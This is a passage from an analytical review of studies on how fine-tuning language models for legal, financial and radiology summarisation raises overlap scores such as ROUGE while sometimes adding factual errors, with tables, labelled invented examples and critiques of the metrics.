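| Mistral, base model | 126 | 64.3 | 13.4 | 20.0 | 7.0 | 11.8 | 54.0 |
| Mistral, fine-tuned | 447 | 63.3 | 43.1 | 48.1 | 23.0 | 26.4 | 65.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 321 | 71.2 | 37.1 | 45.1 | 19.2 | 21.9 | 64.6 |
| Oyez | 332 | 64.0 | 35.1 | 41.6 | 18.1 | 22.1 | 62.9 |
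| Westlaw (156 cases) | 142 | 71.5 | 20.5 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 17.0 | 59.9 |

Fine-tuning more than doubled Mistral's ROUGE-1 and put it ahead of GPT-4 on all four F1 scores. The lead came entirely from recall, as GPT-4 had higher precision on ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and BERTScore and tied on ROUGE-L precision. The fine-tuned model's summaries were longer, so they recovered more of a 750-word syllabus.

GPT-4 might have outscored the fine-tuned model on ROUGE-1 if the prompt had asked for longer summaries. By a rough estimate from the averages, 229 of GPT-4's 321 words matched the syllabus, compared with 283 of the fine-tuned model's 447. If GPT-4 had written another 126 words, it would have tied as long as 54 of them, or 43%, had matched. In the summaries it did write, 71% of the words matched.

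Length is only one part of a syllabus's form. Its fixed phrases and order also supply shared n-grams, as an invented example of a two-sentence holding shows:

- Reference: "Held: The statute is unconstitutional as applied to petitioner. The judgment of the Court of Appeals is reversed."
- Summary C: "Held: The statute is constitutional as applied to petitioner. The judgment of the Court of Appeals is affirmed."
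- Summary D: "The petitioner won. Enforcing the law in this case breached the Constitution, so the Court overturned the earlier decision."

Summary C gets both the holding and the outcome wrong. Summary D gets both right.

| | Summary C | Summary D |
|---|---|---|
| Matching single words (reference has 18) | 16 of 18 | 5 of 19 |
| Matching pairs (reference has 17) | 14 of 17 | 1 of 18 |
| ROUGE-1 F1 | 0.89 | 0.27 |
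| ROUGE-2 F1 | 0.82 | 0.06 |

Only "unconstitutional" and "reversed" tell the reader who won. A model can learn to write the other 16 words from other syllabuses.

An error lowers the score even less in a full-length summary. With 447 words in the summary and 750 in the syllabus, one wrong word lowers ROUGE-1 F1 by 2/1,197, or 0.17 points out of 100. The fine-tuned model led GPT-4 by 3.0 points, or about 18 matching words, so it could have reported the opposite outcome for every case and still kept most of that lead.

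In the real scores, fixed phrases seem to have helped the fine-tuned Mistral, but mainly in the comparison with its base model. Fine-tuning left Mistral's single-word precision almost unchanged and raised its ROUGE-2 precision from 23.4 to 30.1, as one would expect if it had learned stock phrases. Heddaya and colleagues did not train GPT-4 on syllabuses, yet it reached 31.1, so phrasing doesn't explain why GPT-4 came second.

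### What the law students preferred

Heddaya and colleagues paid second- and third-year law students to read opinions and compare five summaries of each: the official syllabus and those from Oyez, Westlaw, GPT-4 and the fine-tuned Mistral. The students didn't know where each summary came from. They ranked the five on four criteria:

- Sensitivity: does the summary include all the relevant information?
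- Specificity: does it leave out irrelevant information?
- Clarity: is it easy to read?
- Style: does it read like the work of a well-trained lawyer?

They also counted the factual errors in each summary. They completed 57 evaluations of 33 cases, enough to reliably detect differences of about half a rank or more.

The students most often preferred GPT-4, especially for clarity. The fine-tuned model still did better than average and matched the official syllabus on all four criteria. Its weakness was accuracy. The students found ten errors, and about 20% of its summaries had at least one.

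GPT-4's summaries also often ranked above the official syllabuses, except on factual correctness. The size of that gap is unclear, but it was probably small. Heddaya and colleagues call accuracy the syllabuses' one advantage over the models, but also describe GPT-4 as "on par with syllabuses" in factual correctness.

The students may have missed some errors. The instructions gave an estimate of 45 minutes per case, but an average opinion and its five summaries total about 8,600 words. Just reading them at 190 words a minute would take all 45 minutes.

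Heddaya and colleagues left the base model out of the students' evaluation because of its poor automatic scores, so the study can't show whether fine-tuning made Mistral less accurate. It does show that overlap metrics ranked a fine-tuned model above a more accurate general one.

### Wrong precedents, facts and procedural history

Heddaya and colleagues compared the summaries that the students had flagged with the opinions and published six examples.

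| Model | In the summary | In the opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, fine-tuned | A rejected law school applicant is Black | The applicant does not belong to a minority group |
| | The precedent is "Sherbert v. Velelline, 416 U. S. 456" | The precedent is "Sherbert v. Verner, 374 U.S. 398" |
| | Police held a man incommunicado for five to seven days after he signed a statement | He testified that this lasted until five to seven days after his arrest |
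| | A District Court ruled for a prisoner and found the Texas death penalty scheme unconstitutional | The court rejected all of the prisoner's arguments |
| GPT-4 Turbo | The Court rejected a state's interest in preserving the flag as a national symbol | The Court assumed that the interest was valid, but found the law unconstitutional as applied |
| | A regulator oversees audits of public companies | The regulator also governs hiring, training and ethics in the accounting industry |

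The fine-tuned model's errors are more serious than GPT-4's. A lawyer who relied on its account of the Texas case would think the lower court had ruled the opposite way. GPT-4's description of the regulator is incomplete rather than false, since supervising audits is part of the regulator's work.

All four of the fine-tuned model's errors contradict the opinion, whereas fine-tuning in the hospital studies mainly added statements that the source didn't mention. This difference is consistent with the reference summaries used here, because syllabuses contain few unsupported additions for a model to imitate. But the four errors are selected examples, so they can't show how common each type of error was.

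The generation method may have caused some of the errors. In about 10% of cases, the model reached the length limit without finishing its summary. Heddaya and colleagues then generated the summary again with random sampling and a repetition penalty, which makes words less likely once they have appeared. In common implementations, the penalty also applies to words in the prompt, which here is the opinion, so it can make the model less likely to copy names and citations exactly.

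The fine-tuned model's summaries also had the largest share of distinct words that did not occur in the opinion, averaging 41.7%, compared with 37.9% for Oyez. The official syllabuses had the lowest share. The model's summaries roughly matched the syllabuses in length and style but followed the opinion's wording less closely. Heddaya and colleagues suggest that this may be related to the model's errors.

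### Whether a language model judged more like the students

Heddaya and colleagues also tested G-Eval, which gives GPT-4 the opinion and a summary to rate on a given criterion. They ranked the summaries of each case by each automatic score and correlated these rankings with the students' rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The last column uses G-Eval ratings for the criterion named in each row.

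| Students' criterion | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | G-Eval, same criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Specificity | −0.32 | −0.26 | −0.11 | 0.06 |
| Clarity | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.23 |
| Style | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.34 |

G-Eval agreed better with the students on clarity, but ROUGE agreed better on sensitivity and style. Summary length could explain much of ROUGE's pattern of agreement, because longer summaries usually contain more information, both relevant and irrelevant, and here they also had higher ROUGE scores.

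The comparison leaves out the students' error counts, so it doesn't show which score best detects errors. G-Eval's consistency ratings look more useful for this. On a scale from 1 to 5, the fine-tuned model had the lowest average, 3.1, while the other four sources averaged between 3.7 and 4.4. GPT-4 may favour its own summaries, but that can't explain why it also rated the three human-written sources above the fine-tuned model. A language model can therefore identify the least accurate source even if it is poor at predicting which summary readers will prefer.

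### Earlier results for Indian and UK judgments

Shukla, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2022), in *Legal Case Document Summarization*, had already found that ROUGE and legal experts disagreed. They compared supervised methods, which learn from reference summaries, with unsupervised ones, which don't. Two recent law graduates and a law professor rated summaries of five Indian Supreme Court judgments on a scale of 0 to 5, while the ROUGE scores cover 100 judgments.

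| Method | Type | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Overall rating | Rating for the final judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSDR | Unsupervised, copies sentences | 0.485 | 0.270 | 3.9 | 4.2 |
| CaseSummarizer | Unsupervised, copies sentences | 0.454 | 0.279 | 3.6 | 2.1 |
| SummaRuNNer | Supervised, copies sentences | 0.493 | 0.274 | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| Gist | Supervised, copies sentences | 0.471 | 0.308 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
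| Legal-Pegasus | Fine-tuned, writes new text | 0.488 | 0.341 | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| BART | Fine-tuned, writes new text | 0.495 | 0.330 | 2.8 | 0.9 |

The experts' overall ranking almost reverses the ROUGE-L ranking. BART had the highest ROUGE-1 but the lowest rating for reporting the final judgment, which is who won the case. ROUGE gives this part little weight because it is short. In the official press summaries of UK Supreme Court cases, it makes up about 5% of the text.

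The experts read very few documents, and they found the newly written summaries poorly organised, often with incomplete sentences. Current models rarely have that problem, so the result is better evidence about ROUGE than about fine-tuning today.

Deroy, Ghosh and Ghosh (2024), in *Applicability of Large Language Models and Generative Models*, found that Legal-LED, which had learned to summarise from 2,700 US litigation releases, reproduced their form when it summarised Indian and UK judgments, inventing American courts and statutes. One summary placed an Indian case before the "U.S. District Court for the District of Ludhiana" (Ludhiana is a city in India). In the summary of a UK case, a British judge agreed to a judgment that barred him from violating the US Securities Act of 1933.

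Deroy and colleagues measured such errors with two scores. Entity precision is the share of names in the summary that also appear in the judgment, and number precision is the same share for numbers. They then trained the legal models further on 7,030 Indian judgments and their summaries.

| Model, tested on Indian judgments | ROUGE-2 F1 | Entity precision | Number precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal-LED, US training only | 0.108 | 0.719 | 0.819 |
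| Legal-LED, also trained on Indian cases | 0.255 | 0.827 | 0.976 |
| Legal-Pegasus, US training only | 0.133 | 0.842 | 0.948 |
| Legal-Pegasus, also trained on Indian cases | 0.251 | 0.854 | 0.995 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, prompted | 0.174 | 0.942 | 0.978 |

Training on cases from the right country improved both overlap and consistency, and Deroy and colleagues no longer saw invented US courts in Legal-LED's summaries. This is a fairer test of adaptation than the comparison with GPT-4, although it started from a model adapted to the wrong country. Compared with GPT-4, both retrained models still have much higher ROUGE-2 and lower entity precision.

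Both precision scores fail to catch correct names and numbers used in the wrong place. In one summary, OpenAI's Davinci model reported a claim for £4.5 million. The judgment mentions 2.5 million US dollars and, separately, a clause 4.5, so a simple number match would accept "4.5". The summary in the US study that got the Texas decision backwards would also pass, because it contains no wrong name or number.

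Asking general models to avoid hallucinations lowered their overlap with the reference summaries. With this instruction, ChatGPT's entity precision on Indian judgments rose from 0.901 to 0.917, but its ROUGE-2 fell from 0.186 to 0.128. Its summaries also contained fewer names, 13.9 on average instead of 16.5, which may explain some of the gain in precision.

### Newer models and other courts

In *Unlocking Legal Knowledge*, Rolshoven, Rasiah and colleagues (2024) found a similar split with newer models. They fine-tuned several small models on Swiss Federal Supreme Court decisions and their headnotes, which are brief official summaries of the key legal points. They gave the larger general models one example in the prompt. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, rated each output against the official headnote for accuracy, completeness, clarity and legal references.

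| Model | BLEU | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Judge's score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B, fine-tuned | 41.8 | 40.0 | 20.0 | 28.0 | 31.4 |
| GPT-4o | 31.9 | 42.1 | 18.9 | 25.9 | 39.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.9 | 41.9 | 19.2 | 27.7 | 41.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.4 | 38.3 | 16.0 | 21.0 | 42.3 |

The fine-tuned model has a clear lead on BLEU, but its lead on ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L, at least over Claude, is within the margin of error. The judge did not have the court's decision, so its score measures agreement with the headnote rather than factual consistency. Fine-tuning substantially raised the small models' scores from the judge, so they score lower than the larger models because the larger models are more capable, not because fine-tuning did harm.

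Stock phrases can't explain all of the overlap here. Rolshoven and colleagues measured how formulaic the headnotes were by comparing them with one another using ROUGE-L. The German and Italian headnotes varied more in phrasing than the summaries in the two other legal collections tested.

Studies of other courts give mixed evidence on automatic judges and scores. *CourtPressGER* (2025), on press releases about German court decisions, reports encouraging agreement between a language model's judgments and those of experts, unlike the result for the US Supreme Court. In *Aligning Language Models for Icelandic Legal Text Summarization* (2025), a legal expert ranked five fine-tuned models' summaries of 25 rulings and most often preferred those from two models with the lowest evaluation scores, which suggests that scores can mislead even when comparing only fine-tuned models.

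More recent general models may make fewer obvious errors. In *CJEUSumm*, Rataj, Steffes and colleagues prompted GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 to summarise decisions of the EU's Court of Justice. The models scored comparatively well on standard metrics, and an informal manual check found no substantial faithfulness problems. The study did not include a fine-tuned model, so it doesn't show whether one would still score higher on overlap metrics.

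Adaptation within one country's legal texts can also improve both kinds of score. Datta, Goswami and colleagues (2026), in *Advantages of Domain Knowledge Injection for Legal Document Summarization*, trained models on Indian legal texts before fine-tuning them on summaries of Indian judgments. ROUGE-2 rose by 20% to 23% over the previous best systems, factual consistency scores also improved, and a law expert confirmed the higher quality. About 90% of the words in the reference summaries belong to passages copied from the judgments, an unusually high share. A model that imitates such references learns to copy from the judgment, which raises overlap and makes invented content less likely.

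SummaC, one of the consistency scores in that study, should be interpreted with caution. Shukla and colleagues had rejected it as unreliable for legal texts because experts' summaries of Indian judgments averaged only 0.485 out of 1. On the same collection, Deroy and colleagues' retrained Legal-LED scored 0.855. The model is unlikely to have been so much more faithful than the experts, so SummaC probably favours summaries that stay close to the judgment's wording.

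## Financial reports: figures that the source does not contain

A program can find many invented sums of money in a summary by searching the source document for them. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, Li and Liu (2026) used this kind of check to compare a general model with versions of it that they had trained on financial text. After the training, most summaries contained at least one amount that was not in the source. The study shows how a learned style can displace the source's content, but Li and Liu report no ROUGE, BLEU or other overlap scores, so any link to higher overlap is an inference.

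### Three versions of one model

Li and Liu fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct with a memory-saving form of LoRA. They trained one version on about 1,000 synthetic examples of financial language, in which the model had to summarise a text, extract its key points or list its risk factors. They trained another version on these examples plus 500 questions and answers about financial concepts and 2,000 calculations, such as ratios and growth rates.

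All versions summarised the same 240 short texts. Of these, 160 were synthetic and 80 came from 10-K filings, the annual reports US public companies submit to their regulator. Half contained absolute figures, such as sums of money. The other half contained none, although some had percentages, so any sum of money in a summary of these texts was unsupported.

Li and Liu sorted invented quantities into three levels by how hard they are to detect:

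- Overt: an amount with a currency, such as "USD 1.3 billion".
- Covert-explicit: an amount without a currency, such as "1011 million".
- Covert-implicit: a claim that implies a quantity, such as "maintained stable debt levels". Unsupported percentages also belong here.

The comparison is reliable only at the first level. Two people checked the summaries of 50 texts, and the program had missed one of the 88 overt cases they agreed on but 34 of the 73 covert-explicit cases. At the third level, the unadapted model had the highest rate, 17.9%, mainly because the program flagged phrases such as "remained stable" that the model had correctly taken from the source.

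### How often the models invented amounts

The table shows the percentage of summaries that the program flagged for an overt invented amount.

| Source documents | Number | Base model | Trained on financial language | Also trained on questions and arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, no absolute figures | 80 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 10-K excerpts, no absolute figures | 40 | 2.5 | 90.0 | 70.0 |
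| Synthetic, with absolute figures | 80 | 0.0 | 58.8 | 95.0 |
| 10-K excerpts, with absolute figures | 40 | 35.0 | 90.0 | 85.0 |
| All | 240 | 5.4 | 82.5 | 90.8 |

The abstract gives 98% instead of 90.8% for the last model. The lower figure is correct, because the detailed counts add up to 218 of 240 summaries. Li and Liu mention revising their "original findings", so the 98% may come from an earlier draft. The base model's counts add up to 15 summaries, or 6.3%, slightly more than the stated 5.4%. But 14 of the 15 come from 10-K excerpts with figures, where Li and Liu found that the program had mistakenly flagged amounts the model had copied correctly. The base model's true rate is therefore close to zero.

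After training on arithmetic, the rate of invented figures on the 10-K excerpts fell from 90% to 77.5%, which is still very high. The overall rate rose only because of the synthetic texts with figures. Li and Liu conclude that arithmetic training makes the problem worse, but their results don't support that conclusion for real reports.

The model trained on arithmetic also had more training examples, 3,500 instead of 1,000. To separate the effect of quantity from that of content, Li and Liu trained a control model on 3,500 examples of financial language alone. Invented overt amounts appeared in 64.6% of its summaries, compared with 90.8% for the model trained on arithmetic. Li and Liu attribute the 26-point difference to the questions and arithmetic.

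However, on all 27 synthetic texts that Li and Liu inspected, the control model repeated one sentence pattern until it reached the length limit. The repeated sentences mostly contained correct figures from the source, which left little room for invented ones. Li and Liu accept that this makes the control's rate of 64.6% too low. It also affects the 26-point gap, which they calculated from that rate, although they say it doesn't. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the arithmetic from that of the questions, because the other model learned from both.

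### Calculating correctly and leaving figures out

Li and Liu distinguish numerical competence, the ability to calculate correctly, from numerical discipline, the tendency not to state amounts that the source doesn't give. They tested competence on 50 financial calculations. The base model got none within 1% of the correct answer. A model trained only on the arithmetic examples got 32% within 1% and 6% exactly right.

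The study reports no summaries from this arithmetic model and no calculation scores for the two fine-tuned models that wrote summaries. It therefore doesn't show one model getting better at arithmetic while inventing more figures. The base model is better evidence for the distinction between calculating and avoiding invented figures. It failed every calculation, but the program flagged only one of its summaries of the 120 texts without absolute figures. A model doesn't need to calculate to leave out a cash flow figure that the source doesn't give. None of the arithmetic examples taught the arithmetic model when to leave a figure out.

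Training on financial language raised the average automatic rating, on a scale from 1 to 5, from 3.8 to 4.9 for extracting key points and from 3.6 to 4.4 for listing risk factors. The average for summaries fell from 4.7 to 1.6, mostly because of invented figures. Testing only the extraction tasks would have missed this drop. Each average covers only ten texts, but a drop this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

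### Where the recurring figures came from

The trained models used the same phrases and amounts in summaries of unrelated texts. The table shows how often some of them appeared. The base model used none of them.

| Phrase | Trained on financial language | Also trained on questions and arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| "operating cash flow of USD" | 97% | 80% |
| "USD 3.3 billion" | 37% | 2% |
| "USD 1033 million" | 28% | 0% |
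| "USD 138 million" | 18% | 27% |
| "USD 1.3 billion" | 14% | 24% |
| "USD 1011 million" | 0% | 50% |

One 10-K excerpt, from the chip company Nvidia, gives 142% growth in data centre revenue and contains no sums of money. The base model's summary included the 142% figure. The summary from the model trained on financial language omitted the data centres and instead gave revenue of USD 1.3 billion, growth of 13%, operating cash flow of USD 1038 million and a fall in operating income.

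Li and Liu call this template injection. They think a model learns during adaptation what a financial summary usually contains, then fills in those items whether or not the source supports them. They suspect the same would happen in medicine and law.

A narrower explanation is that this training set taught the model these phrases and figures. The common amounts changed when the training data changed, and Li and Liu acknowledge that different data would produce different amounts. They describe the financial-language examples as free of confounding numerical cues, but a model would hardly write "operating cash flow of USD" in 97% of its summaries unless the phrase was common in its training. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) supports this explanation, reporting that models' invented answers to unfamiliar questions tend to resemble the answers in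 the unfamiliar examples from their fine-tuning.

Li and Liu don't report how often the recurring amounts appear in the training summaries, or whether the matching source texts contained them. If the source texts lacked them, the model learned to add unsupported details, as models do from XSum's references. If the source texts contained them, the model may never have seen a text without amounts and so never learned to leave them out. Either way, the remedy would be better training examples, and the rates of 80% to 90% are weak evidence about models trained on carefully checked summaries.

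Li and Liu used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next word, and this may also make the figures look more memorised than they are. Suppose a model has learned that a summary needs a revenue figure but gives no amount a probability above 5%. Random sampling would produce many different amounts, while greedy decoding could produce the same one repeatedly. That amount would still be invented, but the model need not have memorised it from particular examples.

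Studies of question answering also suggest that the effect of fine-tuning depends on the training examples. *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (2024) reports that fine-tuning made a model less likely to keep a wrong answer from memory when a supplied document gave the right one. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) cites evidence that fine-tuning has the opposite effect when the model already knows the answers to many of the training examples, since it can then answer without reading the document.

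Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, tested models on questions they had to answer from memory. When half of the training examples contained facts new to the model, its accuracy on other facts it had known fell by about 15 percentage points, but it stayed stable when all the examples contained familiar facts. Training only the attention layers, the parts of the network that relate words to one another, largely prevented the loss. But Li and Liu's adapters also changed only attention layers, and their models still learned the stock phrases. Preventing a model from forgetting facts may therefore not stop it from adding unsupported figures to summaries.

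### Overlap scores in other financial studies

Stock figures raise ROUGE only if the reference summaries have the form that the model has learned. In an invented example, the reference is "The company reported revenue of USD 2.4 billion and operating cash flow of USD 310 million." A summary that replaces the amounts with "USD 3.3 billion" and "USD 1011 million" matches 14 of the 16 words, so its ROUGE-1 F1 is 0.88 although both amounts are wrong. The same summary would score very low against a reference about Nvidia's data centres.

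Reche, Linhares-Pontes and Torres-Moreno (2025), in *Financial News Summarization*, fine-tuned a later version of the same Mistral model on financial news articles. On other articles from the same dataset, whose reference summaries average 21 words, ROUGE-1 rose from 0.226 to 0.514. They state that fine-tuning also reduces hallucinations, but they did not measure factual consistency.

In one example from Reche and colleagues, the source is a regulatory notice about an investment firm's dealings in shares of the insurance broker Aon. The reference summary is just "Form 8.3 - Aon PLC". The fine-tuned model reproduced it exactly and so got perfect ROUGE scores, but the researchers call its summary unusable. The base model's summary at least named the investment firm and the number of shares it bought.

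*ECTSum* (Mukherjee, Bohra and colleagues, 2022) measured both overlap and consistency. It paired 2,425 transcripts of earnings calls, in which companies present their results to investors, with short bullet points from Reuters. It removed bullet points about analysts' estimates, which the calls didn't contain. Its consistency scores were number precision, measured against the transcript, and SummaC, which other researchers found unreliable for legal texts.

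| System | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Number precision | SummaC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECT-BPS, selected sentences only | 0.313 | 0.351 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| LongT5 | 0.438 | 0.471 | 0.812 | 0.516 |
| LED | 0.450 | 0.498 | 0.679 | 0.439 |
| ECT-BPS, full system | 0.467 | 0.514 | 0.916 | 0.518 |
| FLAN-FinBPS | 0.557 | 0.529 | 0.939 | 0.532 |

LED and LongT5 are both models for long documents. LED had slightly higher ROUGE scores, but about 32% of the numbers in its summaries were not in the transcript, compared with 19% for LongT5.

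Mukherjee and colleagues designed ECT-BPS to avoid such errors. One model selects important sentences from the transcript, and a second rewrites them in the style of the Reuters bullet points. The second model receives placeholders instead of numbers, and the program restores the original numbers afterwards. Rewriting raised ROUGE-1 by about half, from 0.313 to 0.467, and lowered number precision from 1.00 to 0.916. Within this one system, learning the style of the references raised overlap and reduced consistency. But copied sentences get a perfect consistency score by definition, so rewriting could not have raised it.

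The two kinds of score mostly agreed on which systems were better. Ten financial analysts at Goldman Sachs compared summaries of 75 calls without knowing which system had written them. They found the ECT-BPS summary more accurate in 60% of cases and the LED summary in 24%. ROUGE and number precision also favoured ECT-BPS.

*Instruction-Guided Bullet Point Summarization of Long Financial Earnings Call Transcripts* (Khatuya, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) describes the last system in the table, which improved on ECT-BPS in every column. The system finds relevant passages by matching the transcript against questions about topics such as revenue and earnings per share, then summarises them with a fine-tuned model. Across the eight trained models in the two studies that write new text, the rankings by ROUGE-1 and by number precision have a correlation of 0.69. But Khatuya and colleagues found correct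 figures attached to the wrong item, an error that number precision can't detect. Neither study tested a model without fine-tuning, so they can't show how adaptation itself affected consistency.

*FiSTECH* (Roychowdhury, Krema and colleagues, 2024) compares a fine-tuned model with its base model, although the task was to write report sections from tables rather than to summarise documents. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 first on 1,000 examples of financial reporting, then on 800 examples in which people had corrected the model's errors. The share of hallucinated answers fell from 20% to 7%, and ROUGE and BLEU rose. Roychowdhury and colleagues describe ROUGE and BLEU as comparing the output with the context given to the model, so the higher scores may mean only that the model followed its input more closely. At least one correction was wrong, as a published example changes a backlog 30% above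 plan to one 30% below it.

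## Radiology and clinical notes: cases where adaptation improved both

In radiology, adapted models have matched experts' summaries more closely than a general model and made fewer errors. A radiology report has a findings section, which describes what the scan shows, and a short impression, which gives the conclusions. In radiology summarisation, the findings are the source document and the radiologist's impression is the reference summary.

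### A specialised model against GPT-4o

In *Comparison of a Specialized Large Language Model with GPT-4o* (*Radiology*, 2025), Zheng, Zhao and colleagues trained the model LLM-RadSum on 956,219 CT and MRI reports. They used ordinary supervised fine-tuning to adapt Llama 2 to reports from one cancer hospital, according to the news article *Specialised AI model surpasses GPT-4o in radiology report summarisation*. They tested the model on reports from the same hospital and four others, and measured overlap with an F1 score based on the longest common subsequence, as in ROUGE-L.

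Three senior radiologists and two clinicians also judged both models' impressions for 1,800 of the test reports, balanced across scan types and body parts. Carey's *Should hospitals pursue local domain LLM adaptation for radiology reports?* and the other news article give the detailed ratings.

| | LLM-RadSum | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Median overlap (F1) | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| Completely consistent with the report | 88.9% | 43.1% |
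| Addresses the clinical question | 91.3% | 72.2% |

The specialised model had almost twice GPT-4o's overlap, and 11.1% of its impressions fell short of complete consistency, against 56.9% of GPT-4o's. The abstract's figure for GPT-4o, "at least 27.8%" of outputs needing adjustment, looks better because it comes from the criterion on which GPT-4o did best, whether the impression addressed the clinical question.

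This is the strongest evidence that higher overlap can go with higher consistency, because experts judged the summaries and the sample was large. In the Supreme Court result, by contrast, a fine-tuned model had better overlap scores than GPT-4 but made more errors. But Zheng and colleagues compared LLM-RadSum with GPT-4o rather than with Llama 2, so the result doesn't show how fine-tuning changed Llama 2's consistency.

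Some of the overlap also reflects one hospital's way of writing. LLM-RadSum's median F1 was 0.75 on reports from the hospital that supplied the training data and 0.44 on reports from the other four. The 88.9% figure combines all five hospitals, so we can't tell from it whether consistency also fell at the other four. The researchers also left out follow-up reports, which often lack a full impression. That may have made the task easier, because a follow-up impression often depends on an earlier scan. In an editorial that Carey quotes, the radiologist Merel Huisman regards the model as a research output rather than a step towards a usable medical device.

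A later study found no such gap in accuracy. In *Comparison of AI-generated radiology impressions*, Phadke, Suresh and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-4.1, given a detailed prompt, with a model fine-tuned on individual radiologists' past reports. The company Rad AI built the fine-tuned model, funded the study and employed several of the researchers. Clinicians rated impressions for 200 CT reports of cancer patients without knowing who or what had written them. The ratings below, on a scale from 1 to 3, come from three radiologists who had not written the original reports.

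| | Original radiologist | Fine-tuned model | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 41 | 34 | 75 |
| Correctness | 2.80 | 2.85 | 2.88 |
| Completeness | 2.73 | 2.66 | 2.91 |
| Conciseness | 2.72 | 2.80 | 1.36 |

The radiologists clearly preferred the fine-tuned model to GPT-4.1 for its brevity rather than its accuracy. The oncologists, who read such reports to treat patients, had no clear preference. The correctness ratings are weak evidence either way, because the radiologists' agreement on them was close to chance (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.03).

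Phadke and colleagues report no overlap scores, but length alone would have favoured the fine-tuned model. A 34-word impression can reach a ROUGE-1 F1 of 0.91 against a 41-word reference, while a 75-word one can't exceed 0.71. An overlap metric could therefore have shown a large difference between two models that the radiologists considered equally correct.

### How F1-RadGraph compares two reports

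Many radiology papers report F1-RadGraph as a measure of factual correctness. Delbrouck, Chambon and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Factual Correctness of Radiology Report Generation with Semantic Rewards*, describe several variants, which all follow the same steps:

1. A trained model finds the clinical terms in the generated text. It labels each as a part of the body or an observation, and each observation as present, absent or uncertain.
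2. It links related terms. An observation may be located at a part of the body or suggest another observation, and one term may modify another.
3. It does the same for the reference.
4. A program counts the labelled terms that both texts share. Stricter variants also require the links to match.

The score is an F1 calculated like ROUGE-1, but using labelled terms instead of words. The model that labels the terms was trained on 500 chest X-ray reports annotated by radiologists.

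An example in *Optimizing the Factual Correctness of a Summary* (Zhang, Merck and colleagues, 2019) shows what the labels add. The findings describe a pneumothorax (air around the lung), fluid around both lungs, and a pacemaker lead that may have moved into a large vein. The first two summaries below come from the paper, and the third adds an invented sentence about the lead.

- Reference: "pneumothorax is seen. bilateral pleural effusions continue."
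- Summary E: "no pneumothorax is observed. bilateral pleural effusions continue"
- Summary F: "pneumothorax is observed on radiograph. bilateral pleural effusions continue to be seen."
- Summary G: Summary F, followed by "The right atrial lead may have moved into the inferior vena cava."

Suppose the labelling model finds four terms in the reference: "pneumothorax", "bilateral", "pleural" and "effusions". Summary E contains the same four terms, but the model labels the pneumothorax as absent, so three match. Suppose also that the sentence about the lead adds three terms.

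| | Summary E | Summary F | Summary G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct according to the findings | No | Yes | Yes |
| ROUGE-L F1 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.39 |
| Matching terms (reference has 4) | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 7 |
| F1-RadGraph | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.73 |

The paper gives ROUGE-L scores of 0.77 and 0.44 for the first two. The standard formula gives different values but the same order. F1-RadGraph penalises the false denial that ROUGE-L rewards. But it ranks Summary G below Summary E, although everything in Summary G is supported and Summary E denies a pneumothorax. Like ROUGE and BLEU, it compares the summary with the reference and penalises supported details that the radiologist left out.

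### A fine-tuned LLaMA that gained on both scores

In the master's thesis *Radiology Report Summarization with Large Language Models*, Idlbi (2025) fine-tuned two models on MIMIC-CXR, a large public collection of chest X-ray reports. Unlike Zheng and colleagues, Idlbi tested each model before and after fine-tuning.

| Model | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L | F1-RadGraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 1.95 → 28.26 | 9.60 → 46.29 | 11.14 → 39.01 |
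| T5-Base | 4.02 → 31.25 | 13.39 → 47.57 | 9.30 → 40.73 |

The abstract gives LLaMA's gains in BLEU-4 and F1-RadGraph as 174% and 111%, because it divides each difference by the average of the starting and final scores. BLEU-4 rose to more than fourteen times its starting score, and F1-RadGraph rose to three and a half times its starting score.

These gains don't show that the model became more consistent with the findings. Half of the reference impressions have nine tokens or fewer, and the base model's very low word precision suggests that it wrote much longer ones. Cutting supported but unneeded details would raise all three scores without correcting any errors.

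Idlbi then trained the LLaMA model further on 174 examples to shorten impressions. On the original task, its F1-RadGraph fell to 13.24 against the reference impressions but was 25.68 against the findings, so the score depends heavily on the comparison text. Without the latter score for the earlier version, these figures can't show which version was more consistent with the findings.

On the shortening task itself, the extra training again raised both of the base model's scores, BLEU-4 from 8.14 to 45.33 and F1-RadGraph from 32.17 to 43.64. But for a patient with possible new cancer in the lining of the abdomen, the trained model wrote "no evidence of disease". That phrase made up a fifth of the reference summaries, and Idlbi thinks the model had learned it as a default.

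### Rewarding correct facts during training

Researchers began training radiology summarisers for factual correctness before large language models became common. An earlier study had found factual errors in about 30% of the summaries produced by a radiology summariser. In response, Zhang and colleagues used CheXpert, a program that identifies which of a list of conditions, such as pneumonia, a summary reports as present. Their factual reward was the share of conditions with the same status in the model's summary and the reference. They then trained models by reinforcement learning with this reward, ROUGE-L, or both. The table shows results for two hospital groups, with a factual F1 also based on CheXpert.

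| Training | Stanford: ROUGE-L | Stanford: factual F1 | Rhode Island: ROUGE-L | Rhode Island: factual F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| References only | 46.6 | 55.9 | 52.2 | 69.3 |
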